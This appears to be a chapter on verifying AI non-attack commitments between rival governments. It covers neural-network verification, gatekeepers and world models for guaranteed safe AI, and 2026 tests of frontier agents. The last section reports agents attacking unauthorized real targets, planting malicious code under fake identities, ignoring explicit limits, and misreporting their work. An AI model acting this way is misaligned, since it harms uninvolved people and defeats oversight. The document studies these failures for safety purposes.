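Here *N* is the network, *X* is a set of possible inputs, and *Y* is the set of acceptable outputs. For example, Katz and colleagues checked that a network never answers "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead and flying toward the drone. They defined *X* as follows:

| Input | Permitted range |
|---|---|
| Distance to the intruder | 1,500 to 1,800 feet |
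| Direction of the intruder | Within 0.06 radians (about 3.4 degrees) of straight ahead |
| Heading of the intruder | At least 3.10 radians from the drone's, so almost exactly opposite |
| Speed of the drone | At least 980 feet per second |
| Speed of the intruder | At least 960 feet per second |

*Y* contains every set of five scores in which "clear of conflict" is not the lowest. Katz and colleagues proved this property for 42 of the networks. They left out the three networks used when the previous advice was "clear of conflict" and the aircraft would stay vertically separated for at least a minute.

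The proof covers every combination of values within these ranges, which testing cannot do. Earlier certification work included 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a network might still give bad advice between two tested points. Trying 100 values of each of the five inputs would take 100⁵, or ten billion, tests and would still leave gaps.

However, the guarantee covers only a region in which the drone has little time to turn. At these speeds the two aircraft approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they would cover the remaining 1,800 feet in less than a second. A strong turn, at three degrees per second, would change the drone's heading by less than three degrees in that time. The proof rules out a glaring error, but it does not show that the drone would receive a warning early enough to escape.

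### A proof by hand

A network with two hidden units is small enough to check on paper. This one is adapted from an example by Katz and colleagues:

*a* = max(0, *x* − 3.5)
*b* = max(0, 3.5 − *x*)
*y* = *a* + *b*

Suppose that *x* can be any number from 0 to 10, and that the claim is that *y* never exceeds 6.5. Each unit is either on or off, which gives four cases:

| Unit *a* | Unit *b* | Possible *x* | Output *y* | Largest *y* |
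|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | Off | 3.5 to 10 | *x* − 3.5 | 6.5 |
| Off | On | 0 to 3.5 | 3.5 − *x* | 3.5 |
| On | On | 3.5 only | 0 | 0 |
| Off | Off | 3.5 only | 0 | 0 |

(The boundary point 3.5 counts as both on and off, which doesn't affect the proof.) The output is at most 6.5 in all four cases, which together cover every permitted *x*, so the claim is true.

Now suppose the claim is that *y* is always at least 0.5. Testing every whole number from 0 to 10 will find no violation, because the lowest outputs, at 3 and 4, are exactly 0.5. But when *a* is on and *b* is off, *y* equals *x* − 3.5, which is below 0.5 whenever *x* is between 3.5 and 4. At *x* = 3.7, the output is 0.2. This counterexample disproves the claim, and anyone can check it by running the network once.

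### From two units to 300

Once every unit is fixed as on or off, the network reduces to linear equations, which computers solve quickly. But each unit doubles the number of cases, so two units give four cases and 300 give 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

Katz and colleagues' program, Reluplex, avoids most of these cases. It searches for a counterexample, an input in *X* whose output is outside *Y*. It starts with the simplex method, a standard procedure for solving linear equations and inequalities, and lets some units temporarily violate the max(0, *z*) rule. It then repairs these violations one at a time. The program splits the problem into two, one with a unit on and one with it off, only after that unit has needed several repairs.

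Each split narrows the range of values that other units can take, and a unit whose *z* can no longer change sign doesn't need to be split. Katz and colleagues often had to split only about 10% of the units. If every branch ends in a contradiction, no counterexample exists and the property is true.

They checked ten properties, including these:

| Situation | Required behavior | Result | Total time |
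|---|---|---|---|
| Distant and much slower intruder | Score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | True for 41 networks, no answer for 4 | 110 hours for the 41 |
| Distant and much slower intruder | "Clear of conflict" never has the worst score | True for 1 network, false for 35 | 23 hours |
| Intruder straight ahead and approaching | Never "clear of conflict" | True for all 42 networks | 8 hours |
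| Intruder far away | "Clear of conflict" | True for the 1 network checked | 50 hours |
| Large vertical separation | Never a strong turn | No answer for the 1 network checked | Timed out |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left" | "Clear of conflict" or "weak left" | False for the 1 network checked | 11 hours |

The counterexample in the last row exposed a real fault, because the network's advice differed from the original table's. Simulations had already suggested this discrepancy, and the designers planned to retrain the network.

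The 35 failures in the second row had a different explanation. The networks tend to repeat their previous advice, even when the intruder is far away, and the researchers decided that this was acceptable, so the property they had written was too strict. Engineers working on their own system can drop such a requirement, but a government whose AI failed an agreed check might also claim that the requirement was too strict. Rivals would have to decide in advance who could revise the requirement.

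### The field in 2025 and 2026

ACAS Xu has since become a routine test in an annual competition for verification programs. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reported eight teams and 25 sets of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reported 13 programs and 30 sets.

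The ACAS Xu set now has 186 problems, because the competition checks four of the ten properties on all 45 networks. Three programs solved every problem within the limit of 116 seconds per problem. They proved 139 of the claims and found counterexamples to the other 47.

The best programs now rely on bounds. In the two-unit network, if *x* is between 0 and 10, then *a* is at most 6.5 and *b* is at most 3.5, so *y* is at most 10. This bound is quick to compute but too loose to prove that *y* never exceeds 6.5, because it adds the maximums of *a* and *b*, which never occur at the same input. Splitting the input range at 3.5 proves the limit, since *a* is zero and *y* is at most 3.5 below that point, and *b* is zero and *y* is at most 6.5 above it. Programs repeat this bounding and splitting on graphics chips, which can handle many branches at once.

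α,β-CROWN won, solving 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main part of the competition, and vibecheck came second with 3,108. Vibecheck's developers built it in two months with Claude Code, mostly using Anthropic's Opus 4.8 model, so AI can already help build tools for verifying neural networks.

The largest network in the competition was VGGNet16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion, more than 1,200 times as many. The VGGNet16 problems also cover small regions of the input space. Each involves checking whether limited changes to the pixels of one image could alter its classification, and some allow changes to only a single pixel.

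Katz and colleagues proved that checking properties of this kind is NP-complete, so every known method can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem in the worst case. Ladner and colleagues report a trial of α,β-CROWN on 60,000 problems from six image classifiers trained with the aim of making them provably robust. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per problem, about 5% remained unsolved. Widening one of the networks raised the share of its problems left unsolved from 6.6% to 14.3%, but widening another made almost no difference.

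### Attempts on language models

Modern language models use an architecture called the transformer, which involves more complicated operations than max(0, *z*). The competition includes two transformers that classify images, but their designers deliberately made them tiny. Each has fewer than 80,000 parameters and only two or three layers.

The networks in another set of problems, safeNLP, classify sentences. One recognizes when a user is asking whether they are talking to a robot, and another deals with medical questions. A separate language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in space. Researchers reword a sentence in many ways and find the smallest box that contains all the resulting points. A verifier then tries to prove that the network classifies every point in the box correctly.

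This gives a region *X* that only roughly captures the meaning of a sentence. A new rewording may fall outside the box, and many points inside it may not correspond to any sentence. The proof also covers only the small classifier, which has 128 hidden units, and not the language model that produced the numbers.

For full-size language models, researchers have mostly turned to other kinds of guarantee. *Vertex-Softmax* (2026) explains that these apply to a filter around the model, a particular distribution of prompts, or rules that a monitor enforces while the model runs. They do not establish the worst that the model itself could do. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) aims to rigorously bound the probability of rare unsafe outputs. Such a bound could be useful, but a rival worried about a deliberate attack would want to know whether someone could find and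 trigger those rare cases.

*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) takes a more theoretical approach, using simple mathematical models of computation to analyze what language models can do. It assumes that the opacity of language models is still a fundamental problem for certification. The team behind NeuralSAT, one of the competing verifiers, has also begun work on large GPT models, but no problem in the competition required a proof about a full-size language model.

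### When a proof does not match the computer

Most verifiers reason about exact real numbers, while computers round their results. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) points out that rounding can make a result depend on the order of operations. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which it rounds to 100, and adding a second 0.4 gives 100 again. But if it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

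Such errors are tiny, but they can change an answer when two scores are nearly equal. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, trained networks to classify small images and used a verifier to confirm that no slight change to certain images could alter the classification, then found slight changes that did. The errors also varied with the software and hardware that ran the network, so a proof that holds on one machine might fail on another with the same weights.

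Jia and Rinard found that wrong verification results are easier to produce when the attacker also designs the network. In an agreement between rivals, the party under inspection would supply the network, so a dishonest government could look for one that passes the verifier but misbehaves in practice. The remedy is to use a verifier that accounts for every rounding error on the machine that will run the network, or to use networks that avoid arithmetic that rounds.

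Verifiers also contain ordinary bugs. In the 2026 competition, eight of the 13 programs gave at least one wrong answer or reported a violation without a valid counterexample. The winner did so once and NeuralSAT 94 times. Anyone can check a reported violation by running the counterexample through the network, but a false claim that a property holds is harder to catch. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require proof certificates, which another party can check by machine without trusting the program that produced them.

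A verifier also needs the network's weights, which rivals would want to keep secret. The neutral data center that Harack and colleagues propose could run the verifier and release only the result, if both sides trusted the facility.

### Why "do not attack" is not a region of inputs

Even if engineers solved all these problems and could verify a network of any size, they would still have to write down *X* and *Y*. This is fairly easy for ACAS Xu, because "an intruder straight ahead" translates directly into a range of distances and angles.

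"Do not attack" has no such translation because, as with requests for help with a cyberattack, an agent can receive exactly the same text in a harmless case and a hostile one. An instruction to delete the files on a server may be routine maintenance or an attack, depending on who owns the server. Ownership is a fact outside the input, so no region of input values separates the two cases.

Engineers could instead choose a property that depends only on outputs, such as never producing a command to contact a listed network address. This property has the right form for a proof, but ordinary blocking software can enforce the ban without a proof. A proof would be most valuable for attacks that a simple filter cannot recognize, but those attacks are also the hardest to describe as a region of outputs.

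An agent also acts over many steps. It might copy a password on Monday, open a connection on Tuesday and shut down a power station on Wednesday, and each step might look harmless by itself. A guarantee about single outputs would not cover the plan unless it also described how each action changes what the agent can do next.

ACAS Xu has a simpler version of the same problem. Katz and colleagues proved statements about the advice that the networks give, but left for future work whether following that advice prevents collisions. That also depends on how accurate the drone's sensors are, how quickly the drone turns, and what the other aircraft does. To prove that the aircraft stay apart, engineers would need a mathematical model of how the aircraft move as well as a description of the network.

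## Proving safety against a world model that both sides accept

The proofs about ACAS Xu cover only the network's advice, but a promise not to attack concerns how the AI's actions affect someone else. A line of research called guaranteed safe AI tries to extend proofs to those effects by adding a mathematical description of the world the AI operates in.

### Three components

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) builds the guarantee from three components. A world model describes how the system's actions change its surroundings. A specification states which of those effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces evidence, ideally a proof certificate, that the system meets the specification as long as the world behaves as the model describes. The result is a numerical bound, such as "the chance of a blackout within a year is at most 0.1%."

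They grade each component by how much safety it would provide if engineers managed to build it:

| Level | World model | Specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None | No measurable guarantee |
| 1 | A simulator learned from data that nobody can read | Human judges rate the system | Improvised tests |
| 2 | Machine-learned models of cause and effect, tested against human-made ones | Plain-language rules that an opaque AI interprets | Standard tests |
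| 3 | Models of cause and effect that experts fully audit | Handwritten formal rules for limited properties | Standard tests with randomized details |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of physics | Formal rules that use neural networks to recognize human concepts | Automated attempts to provoke failures |
| 5 | None needed, because the guarantee holds in every possible world | AI-written rules whose parts humans audit | The same, guided by the system's internal states |
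| 6 | | Handwritten formal rules for safety in general | A search that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | | Everything people might want, in every context | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | | | The same, with a known limit on what remains unchecked |
| 9 | | | A proven upper limit on the chance of failure |
| 10 | | | Such a proof, short enough for people to read |

One system can mix levels, for example by modeling its sensors rigorously and its human users loosely. Dalrymple and colleagues think strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. Rivals who want only a promise not to attack could aim for a level 3 specification, since they would not have to write down everything people want.

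### A gate between the AI and the world

David Dalrymple turned these ideas into a research program at the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) calls the component that checks the AI a gatekeeper.

In one version, a capable but untrusted AI proposes an action, and an AI searches for a proof that the action keeps the risk below the agreed limit. A small program checks this proof against the world model and the specification. If the proof is valid, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, control passes to a backup controller that performs the task less well but stays safe in a wider range of situations. Meanwhile, a monitor compares sensor readings with the model, so the backup can also take over if the world stops behaving as the model predicts.

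Checking every action can be too slow, so engineers might instead verify the whole controller before deploying it. But that proof would have to cover every situation the controller could meet, and there may be far too many to check one by one, as with ACAS Xu.

In either version, the gatekeeper's check does not depend on why the AI wants to act. An AI with hostile goals could propose an attack, but could carry it out only if the attack passed the check. Rivals would therefore not need to verify the AI's full objectives. This works only if the AI cannot bypass the gatekeeper, which depends on physical limits on its actuators (the channels through which it affects the world).

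Finding a proof may take a very powerful AI, but Dalrymple and colleagues note that a few hundred lines of handwritten code can check it. Experts from both governments could read that much code. Dalrymple and colleagues hope such proofs will help parties with little trust in each other to cooperate, and compare the proofs to the checks that made several nuclear treaties possible.

### Agreeing on what an action would cause

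The comparison with nuclear treaties is only partly right, because a certificate that an AI will not harm a rival rests on a prediction, and two honest governments may predict different things. At Votkinsk, by contrast, American inspectors measured a missile's length, which Soviet officials could measure too.

Suppose an AI belonging to country A sends a command that shuts down a server in country B. The shutdown may be harmless if the server holds old photographs, or it may black out a city if a power company uses the server. To judge the danger, B needs a model of what the server does and what depends on it.

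If A writes the model, A can produce a valid proof that its AI is harmless by assuming that nothing important in B runs on such servers. B can check every line of the proof and still have no reason to feel safe, because the certificate removes the need to trust the prover but not the need to trust the assumptions. In *Safeguarded AI*, a May 2026 update of Dalrymple's plan, Ammann acknowledges that as proofs scale up, trust concentrates in the specifications and the assumptions around them.

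The two governments must also agree on the specification. They might disagree about whether a five-minute power cut or an accident counts as an attack. Dalrymple suggests counting harm to people who would have been unharmed if the AI had done nothing. Under that rule, A's AI could do nothing while criminals attacked B's power grid. A might think this obviously fair, but B might want A to take some responsibility for attacks from its territory.

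### One AI, three estimates

Suppose A uses an AI agent to defend its networks. When hackers attack, the agent shuts down the server they are using, which is often a hijacked machine in another country. It shuts down one server in B each day. A and B agree to count any shutdown that disables part of B's power grid as an attack on B, deliberate or not. A promises to keep the chance of such an attack within a year below 1%.

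If the risk on any one day is *p*, the risk over a year is

1 − (1 − *p*)³⁶⁵.

A's engineers believe that power companies in B keep their control systems on separate machines, so they set the daily risk at one in a million, or about 0.04% a year. B's engineers know that some small power companies rent ordinary commercial servers, so they set it at one in a thousand, or about 31% a year. Both calculations are correct, but A's agent is well within the limit under A's model and far over it under B's.

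The parties do not have to settle which model is right. They can put both on an agreed list, perhaps with a third from neutral engineers, and require a proof that the risk stays below 1% in every model on the list. A's agent fails this test as it stands. But suppose that B keeps a register of servers its power companies use, and that the agent must consult it before acting. If all three models assume that the register catches 99% of these servers, each daily risk falls by a factor of 100:

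| Model | Daily risk without the register | Yearly risk without the register | Yearly risk with the register |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.04% | 0.0004% |
| Neutral engineers' | 1 in 50,000 | 0.7% | 0.007% |
| B's | 1 in 1,000 | 31% | 0.4% |

The agent now meets the limit in all three models, so B can accept the guarantee without accepting A's view of its power grid. The drawback for A is that the agent responds more slowly, and some hackers will escape while it waits for an answer.

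Requiring a proof for every model is safer for B than taking an average. Without the register, the average yearly risk across the three models is about 10%. A could lower this average below 1% by adding 40 more models as optimistic as its own, but no number of optimistic models would change the result in B's model. However, if every model requires a proof, B could block almost anything by adding one absurdly pessimistic model, so the parties would need a procedure for deciding which models belong on the list.

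The yearly figures treat *p* as the chance of an attack on a given day if none has happened before it. If *p* is instead the overall chance of an attack on a given day, and days with attacks tend to cluster, the formula no longer applies. But the yearly risk still can't exceed the sum of the daily risks. In B's model, that sum is 36.5% without the register and 0.365% with it, so the promise holds even if the days are not independent.

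### The attack route that nobody modeled

Suppose A's agent also helps maintain a free software package whose updates B's power companies install automatically. All three models describe what happens when the agent shuts down a server, but none connects software updates to the power grid. The agent then writes an update that stops the grid's control systems, either by mistake or because of a goal nobody knew it had. The gatekeeper approves the update because it has no effect on the grid in any of the models.

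If the chance of such an update is one in a thousand per day, the yearly risk is back to about 31%, while the certificate still gives a limit of 0.4%. The proof is correct for its three models, but all three leave out the possibility of such an update, and adding a hundred more models with the same omission would not help.

Dalrymple and colleagues require the world model to cover every effect that matters to the specification, and to exaggerate the possible effects where feasible. A system whose world model omits an attack route therefore fails their definition of guaranteed safe. But no proof can establish that a model has left nothing out, so the parties would have to judge for themselves whether it is complete.

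The two sides can at least allow for error in the model. If the chance that the model is wrong at each step is at most ε, a system that provably meets its specification in the model will meet it in reality over *n* steps with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If engineers think the model has a one in 10,000 chance of being wrong each day, the chance that it stays right for a year is 0.9999³⁶⁵, or about 96.4%. Even a proof of zero risk in the model would then leave up to a 3.6% chance of an attack, which is above the agreed 1%. Doubts about the model may therefore limit the guarantee more than any weakness in the proof. ε would also be a guess, and rivals might disagree about it as much as they disagree about the model.

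A stricter gate would reject any type of action that the models do not describe. It would have stopped the update, but also every harmless update and anything else the engineers had not yet analyzed.

### Negotiating the model

In an earlier plan, the Open Agency Architecture, Dalrymple had considered how people with conflicting interests might build a model together. The plan was far more ambitious than a promise between two rivals. He wanted a formal model of much of the world, and an AI that would use it to end the period in which advanced AI could cause a catastrophe.

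Kolly and Segerie explain the plan in an article that Dalrymple proofread. Language models would turn existing scientific knowledge into a formal model, and people would check it line by line. Because scientific theories compete, the result would be a collection of models, and the AI would have to behave acceptably in the worst of them. A system like those programmers use to track code changes would record who approved or rejected each change, and why.

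Other language models would help people express their wishes in the world model's formal language. They would also look for extreme outcomes that satisfied every stated wish but that people would still hate. Most of the wishes would be limits on harm, and many would conflict. The system would therefore generate several possible policies, estimate how much each party would gain from each one, and use a bargaining rule to choose. One well-known rule, from the mathematician John Nash, multiplies the parties' gains and picks the policy with the highest product. It would choose a policy that gives A and B 5 each, which scores 25, over one that gives A 8 and B 2, which scores 16.

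Two rivals could use this procedure for a much smaller model. Dalrymple's main reason for hope also applies to narrow commitments. People can protect their hearing without understanding music by keeping the sound below 80 decibels, and he suggests that a few limits might similarly prevent the worst outcomes without capturing everything people value. But he is confident of this only for a period of weeks, until someone finds a better solution, and Kolly and Segerie warn that relying on such limits for decades could be dangerous. A treaty between rivals would probably have to last for years.

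Bargaining also turns some of the political conflict into a dispute over the mathematics. Kolly and Segerie ask who would take part, how much weight each party would get, and how anyone would measure its gains and losses. Two governments could easily answer the first question, but the server example suggests that they would fight over the other two. Each would have an incentive to exaggerate its losses.

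### Can anyone model people and politics?

Critics doubt that an adequate model is possible when the outcome depends on human decisions. If A's agent shuts down the wrong server, the damage may depend on whether an engineer restarts it in time and whether a general in B thinks a war has begun. Dalrymple and colleagues agree that a model of human behavior is unlikely to be both understandable and highly accurate.

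Their answer is to list the ways a person might behave, without giving a probability for each, and require the verifier to prove that the system is safe under all of them. This works well for the engineer, who might restart the server in a minute, in a day or never, but it is much less useful for the general. If the list includes "launches missiles after any suspicious event," almost no action can be proved safe. If A removes that item because it seems absurd, A has made a political judgment that B's generals may not share.

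For early projects, Dalrymple looks for fields in which scientists broadly agree on how things work, can measure them in enough detail, and can make predictions that don't depend on tiny differences in starting conditions. Electricity grids may meet these criteria, but international crises clearly do not.

Negotiators could avoid much of this difficulty by leaving political outcomes out of the specification. A promise that the agent will not provoke B into war requires a model of B's leaders, but for a promise that it will not disable B's grid, a model of computers and power lines is enough. The grid promise offers less protection, but the two sides have some chance of agreeing on what would break it.

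### Missing data and expensive proofs

Even the purely technical parts of the model need a lot of information. Kolly and Segerie point out that much of what people know is not in a form that computers can use, and that nobody knows how much of nature and civilization the full Open Agency model would have to include. They also note that the model could omit some subjects, because the check would stop the AI from attempting anything risky in them. For instance, the model would not need a complete theory of physics if the AI could not interfere with physics experiments.

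Dalrymple and colleagues also reply that AI could seriously threaten humanity only if it could plan reliably in the real world, which would show that sufficiently accurate models are possible. This may be true, but negotiators can't use an accurate model inside an AI unless both sides can read and accept it.

They also argue that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a formal model makes them explicit. This is a fair answer to anyone who would rely on testing alone. But some promises need fewer assumptions. For example, software can block listed network addresses without a model of B's power grid.

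Another objection is that the Open Agency plan would be hard to carry out. Kolly and Segerie think it would require leading AI companies to stop building larger models for at least a year, and that it could fail quickly if even one refused. They also report a claim by Vanessa Kosoy, who helped develop the mathematics behind the plan, that only three people in the world fully understood it, whereas two rival governments would each need auditors who did.

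Proponents expect AI to do most of the work of proving safety. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest training a system only on mathematics and computer science, so that it could find proofs without learning much about the outside world. They also expect costs to fall over time, because developers can reuse a specification and a method of proof for many later systems but must repeat tests for each new one.

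Dalrymple estimates what a country would give up by using the most advanced AI only behind such guarantees. He hopes the restriction would last ten years, during which verified AI would earn about 17% of what unrestricted AI would. He discounts future income at 5.33% a year, so the first ten years account for 40.5% of all future value. The country would keep 0.405 × 0.17 + 0.595, or about 66%, of the value of unrestricted AI. He argues that both sides could then rationally cooperate, as in the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman describe. He thinks people currently expect the restriction to last closer to 30 years, with verified AI earning about 3% of what unrestricted AI would. By the same calculation, the country would keep only about 23%, and neither side would want the deal. The argument therefore depends on whether researchers can develop profitable verified AI soon.

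### A shared model is also a map of targets

A proof that A's agent will not damage B's power grid needs a model that describes which machines the grid depends on and how the grid fails. This description would be extremely useful to A's military planners. Sharing it would make B safer from accidents but more exposed to deliberate attack, so B might withhold the details or falsify them. The register of servers creates the same problem, because A could discover B's important servers by querying the register for one address after another.

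Ammann wants certificates that outsiders can check without seeing sensitive information. One possible method is zero-knowledge proofs, which convince someone that a statement is true without revealing why. She says that this problem needs more research, as does confirming that a proof applies to the system actually in use.

Such techniques can hide the steps of a proof, but B is mainly worried about the assumptions, which it cannot audit without reading them. The parties might divide the work. B could write the part of the model that describes its own grid, and a neutral data center like the one Harack and colleagues propose could combine the parts and run the verifier. A would then have to accept B's description without seeing it. B could exaggerate the grid's weaknesses to make A's agent fail the test, and A would have trouble proving that B had done so.

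### What became of the ARIA program

When ARIA's program began, Dalrymple wanted its open software to let different parties check certificates from each other's AI systems and confirm that those systems followed internationally agreed rules. He planned to demonstrate a gatekeeper in at least one practical field, such as balancing an electricity grid. Another part of the program would train AI to build the models, find the proofs and control the equipment. Dalrymple wanted a secure organization to do that work and keep most of it secret, because the results could also help people misuse AI.

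The agency canceled the training part in November 2025. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose AI models were improving faster than he had expected, and that many of the abilities he had planned to fund would probably arrive anyway. He had thought it more likely than not that none of the applicants would win the funding.

The program then moved further from its original purpose. Ammann, who replaced Dalrymple as director, redirected the £18 million set aside for training to the mathematical tools. She also concluded that countries had become less likely to agree on a gatekeeper in time, and decided to focus on making society more resilient. Dalrymple stayed on as a technical adviser.

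The program's web page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, gives another reason for the change. The original plan assumed that developers might not make the most dangerous AI openly available, which ARIA now considers false. A gatekeeper offers little protection if anyone can run a similar AI without one.

ARIA dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems such as power grids but let the existing ones finish. One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of how those chains operate, and is now testing AI tools with companies. ARIA also funded six teams to study how specifications could reflect the values of the people they affect.

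Most of the new money for applications goes to cybersecurity. ARIA is spending £22 million of the program's £59 million budget on eight projects that use AI to help prove the security of real software and hardware, including code on millions of Android phones and systems for containing AI agents. The program will end in late 2027. This work has some precedent in an earlier program run by DARPA, the American military's research agency, in which software with proven security properties withstood long attempts to hack real machines, including a helicopter with people on board.

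ARIA reports that the program has produced models of supply chains and a growing set of tools. It does not report a gatekeeper that controls a leading AI system in everyday use, or a world model that rival states have negotiated.

The cybersecurity work may still help rivals, though not in the way Dalrymple first planned. In 2025 his favorite candidate for a demonstration was a firewall, mathematically proven secure, that would protect power grids, water systems and air traffic control. B could install such a firewall without asking A's permission or showing A how B's grid works. If the firewall reduced the damage A's AI could do, B would lose less if A proved dishonest, so B would need less confidence in A's promise before cooperating.

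## Testing whether frontier models stay within their authorized targets

Nobody can yet prove that a leading AI model will never attack, but testers can give a model a task and watch what it does. In 2026 they measured whether a model with permission to attack certain computers leaves all others alone, which is close to the property that worries rivals. The tester lists the permitted targets and counts the runs in which the model targets anything else, so the test does not need a definition of "attack" that covers every case.

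Staying within authorized targets is a weaker commitment than restraint, because a government could authorize its AI to attack a rival, and a model that respected its authorization perfectly would obey. Good test results would therefore reassure the rival about accidents and about agents that exceed their orders. Patell and Guest's guarantee would also require a model that refuses an order to attack.

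### Ten runs on the live internet

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, first measured by accident whether models stay within their authorized targets. In July 2026 it was comparing two cyber ranges, simulated networks that models attack as an exercise. Seven models attempted the exercise, with 122 runs in total. In 10 of those runs, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organizations on the live internet, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, published that August.

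AISI counted 19 such actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press for its approval. The project's maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

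The conditions were unusually permissive. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, filters that normally block dangerous activity. OpenAI notes that the instructions listed the networks the agents could attack and named several systems they could not, but did not explain how they could use the open internet. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the task look impossible to solve without breaking the limits. That mistake does not fully explain the violations, because agents also broke the limits in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended.

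The 21% is not a general rate for Mythos 5 either. Most of the actions came from one sustained effort by one agent. That agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used, so the runs were not independent.

The unsanctioned activity began on July 25, and AISI noticed it on July 28, when its general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system. AISI owned the machines and could see everything the agents did. A foreign inspector would probably have less access and take longer to notice.

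These results were a sharp change from the previous year. AISI's review of its first two years of testing found no harmful or spontaneous behavior in any model. Computer Weekly covered the review in December 2025 in *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*.

### The same temptation in a simulation

After the incident, AISI built a test for this kind of behavior. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 scenarios in which a model faces a difficult cybersecurity exercise, earlier attempts have failed, and internet access seems to have been left on. They ran each scenario five times with the classifiers off. Other AI models simulated everything outside the tested model, so the tested model could not reach any real system.

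AISI tested GPT-6 Astra shortly before OpenAI planned to release it, and the model completed an attack on an unauthorized target in 29.2% of runs. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports rates of 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for the older GPT-5.5, though AISI ran GPT-5.5 on fewer scenarios. Some runs ended while the model was still stuck on an early step, so longer runs might have produced higher rates.

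Clearer instructions greatly reduced attacks on unauthorized targets but did not eliminate them. In the ten scenarios that had most often led GPT-6 Astra to attack such targets in early testing, it did so in 26 of 50 runs. Souly and colleagues then added one line stating that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. The model still attacked unauthorized targets in 4 of 49 runs, about 8%, even though the instructions now explicitly excluded them.

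In the same ten scenarios, GPT-6 Astra asked for permission to do something specific in 82% of runs. The same automated reply always told it to proceed using its best judgment, and in 44% of runs it treated this as approval. A rule against unauthorized attacks would therefore have to specify who can authorize an attack and in what form.

The measured rate also depends on the details of the test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that in an earlier round of AISI's testing, the model went out of bounds in 60 of 499 runs (12%), and in 2 of 500 when the instructions were clearer. AISI then made its simulation more realistic and may have changed what it counted. The published rate was more than twice the earlier 12%.

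AISI also re-examined the July incident. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) restarted Mythos 5 in a simulation from the point just before its attack on the software project. They edited the notes it was working from to make it increasingly clear that the target was a real person with no part in the exercise. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample, even after 16 such edits. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

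When the researchers asked Mythos 5 directly, it usually answered correctly that the attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. Six of the seven models in this experiment frequently attacked in situations where they gave such answers. An inspector who interviewed these models about their intentions would have been misled, which is a good reason to check behavior instead.

### OpenAI's tests and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

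OpenAI and AISI tested the same kind of property, but their tests ranked GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra in opposite orders. OpenAI wrote its test after its agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation in July. The test gave models very hard hacking problems and placed an easier, unauthorized target nearby. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on that target in 55.4% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra never did. In AISI's test, GPT-6 Astra did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol by a factor of almost five.

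Both results may be accurate. OpenAI's test offered two planted targets inside the test system, while AISI's offered a whole simulated internet. A model could learn to stay within its authorized targets in one setting but not the other. OpenAI acknowledges that its result of zero provides limited evidence about other tasks. A government that wanted to present GPT-6 Astra as safe could cite OpenAI's test, and a rival government could cite AISI's in response.

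Later that September, OpenAI shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model sometimes carried on without asking the user, relied on outside tools when this was unsafe, and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done.

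These faults include more than attacks on unauthorized computers, and neither account gives a failure rate. Still, the accounts show that a company can measure whether a model stays within its authorization and act on the result. But the company also chose the test and the passing grade, and it could have released the model despite the result.

The fault may be hard to remove without making the model less useful. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, GPT-6.1 Astra was better than its predecessor at finishing difficult tasks. Developers want an agent to persist when it meets an obstacle, but some obstacles are limits it should respect.

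### How much a clean record proves

Suppose that a model does pass every test. If it breaks its limits in a fraction *p* of cases, the chance that *n* independent tests all come out clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that remains plausible is the one at which such a record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

When *p* is small, the solution is close to *p* = 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So after *n* tests without a violation, a tester can be 95% confident that the violation rate is below 3/*n*.

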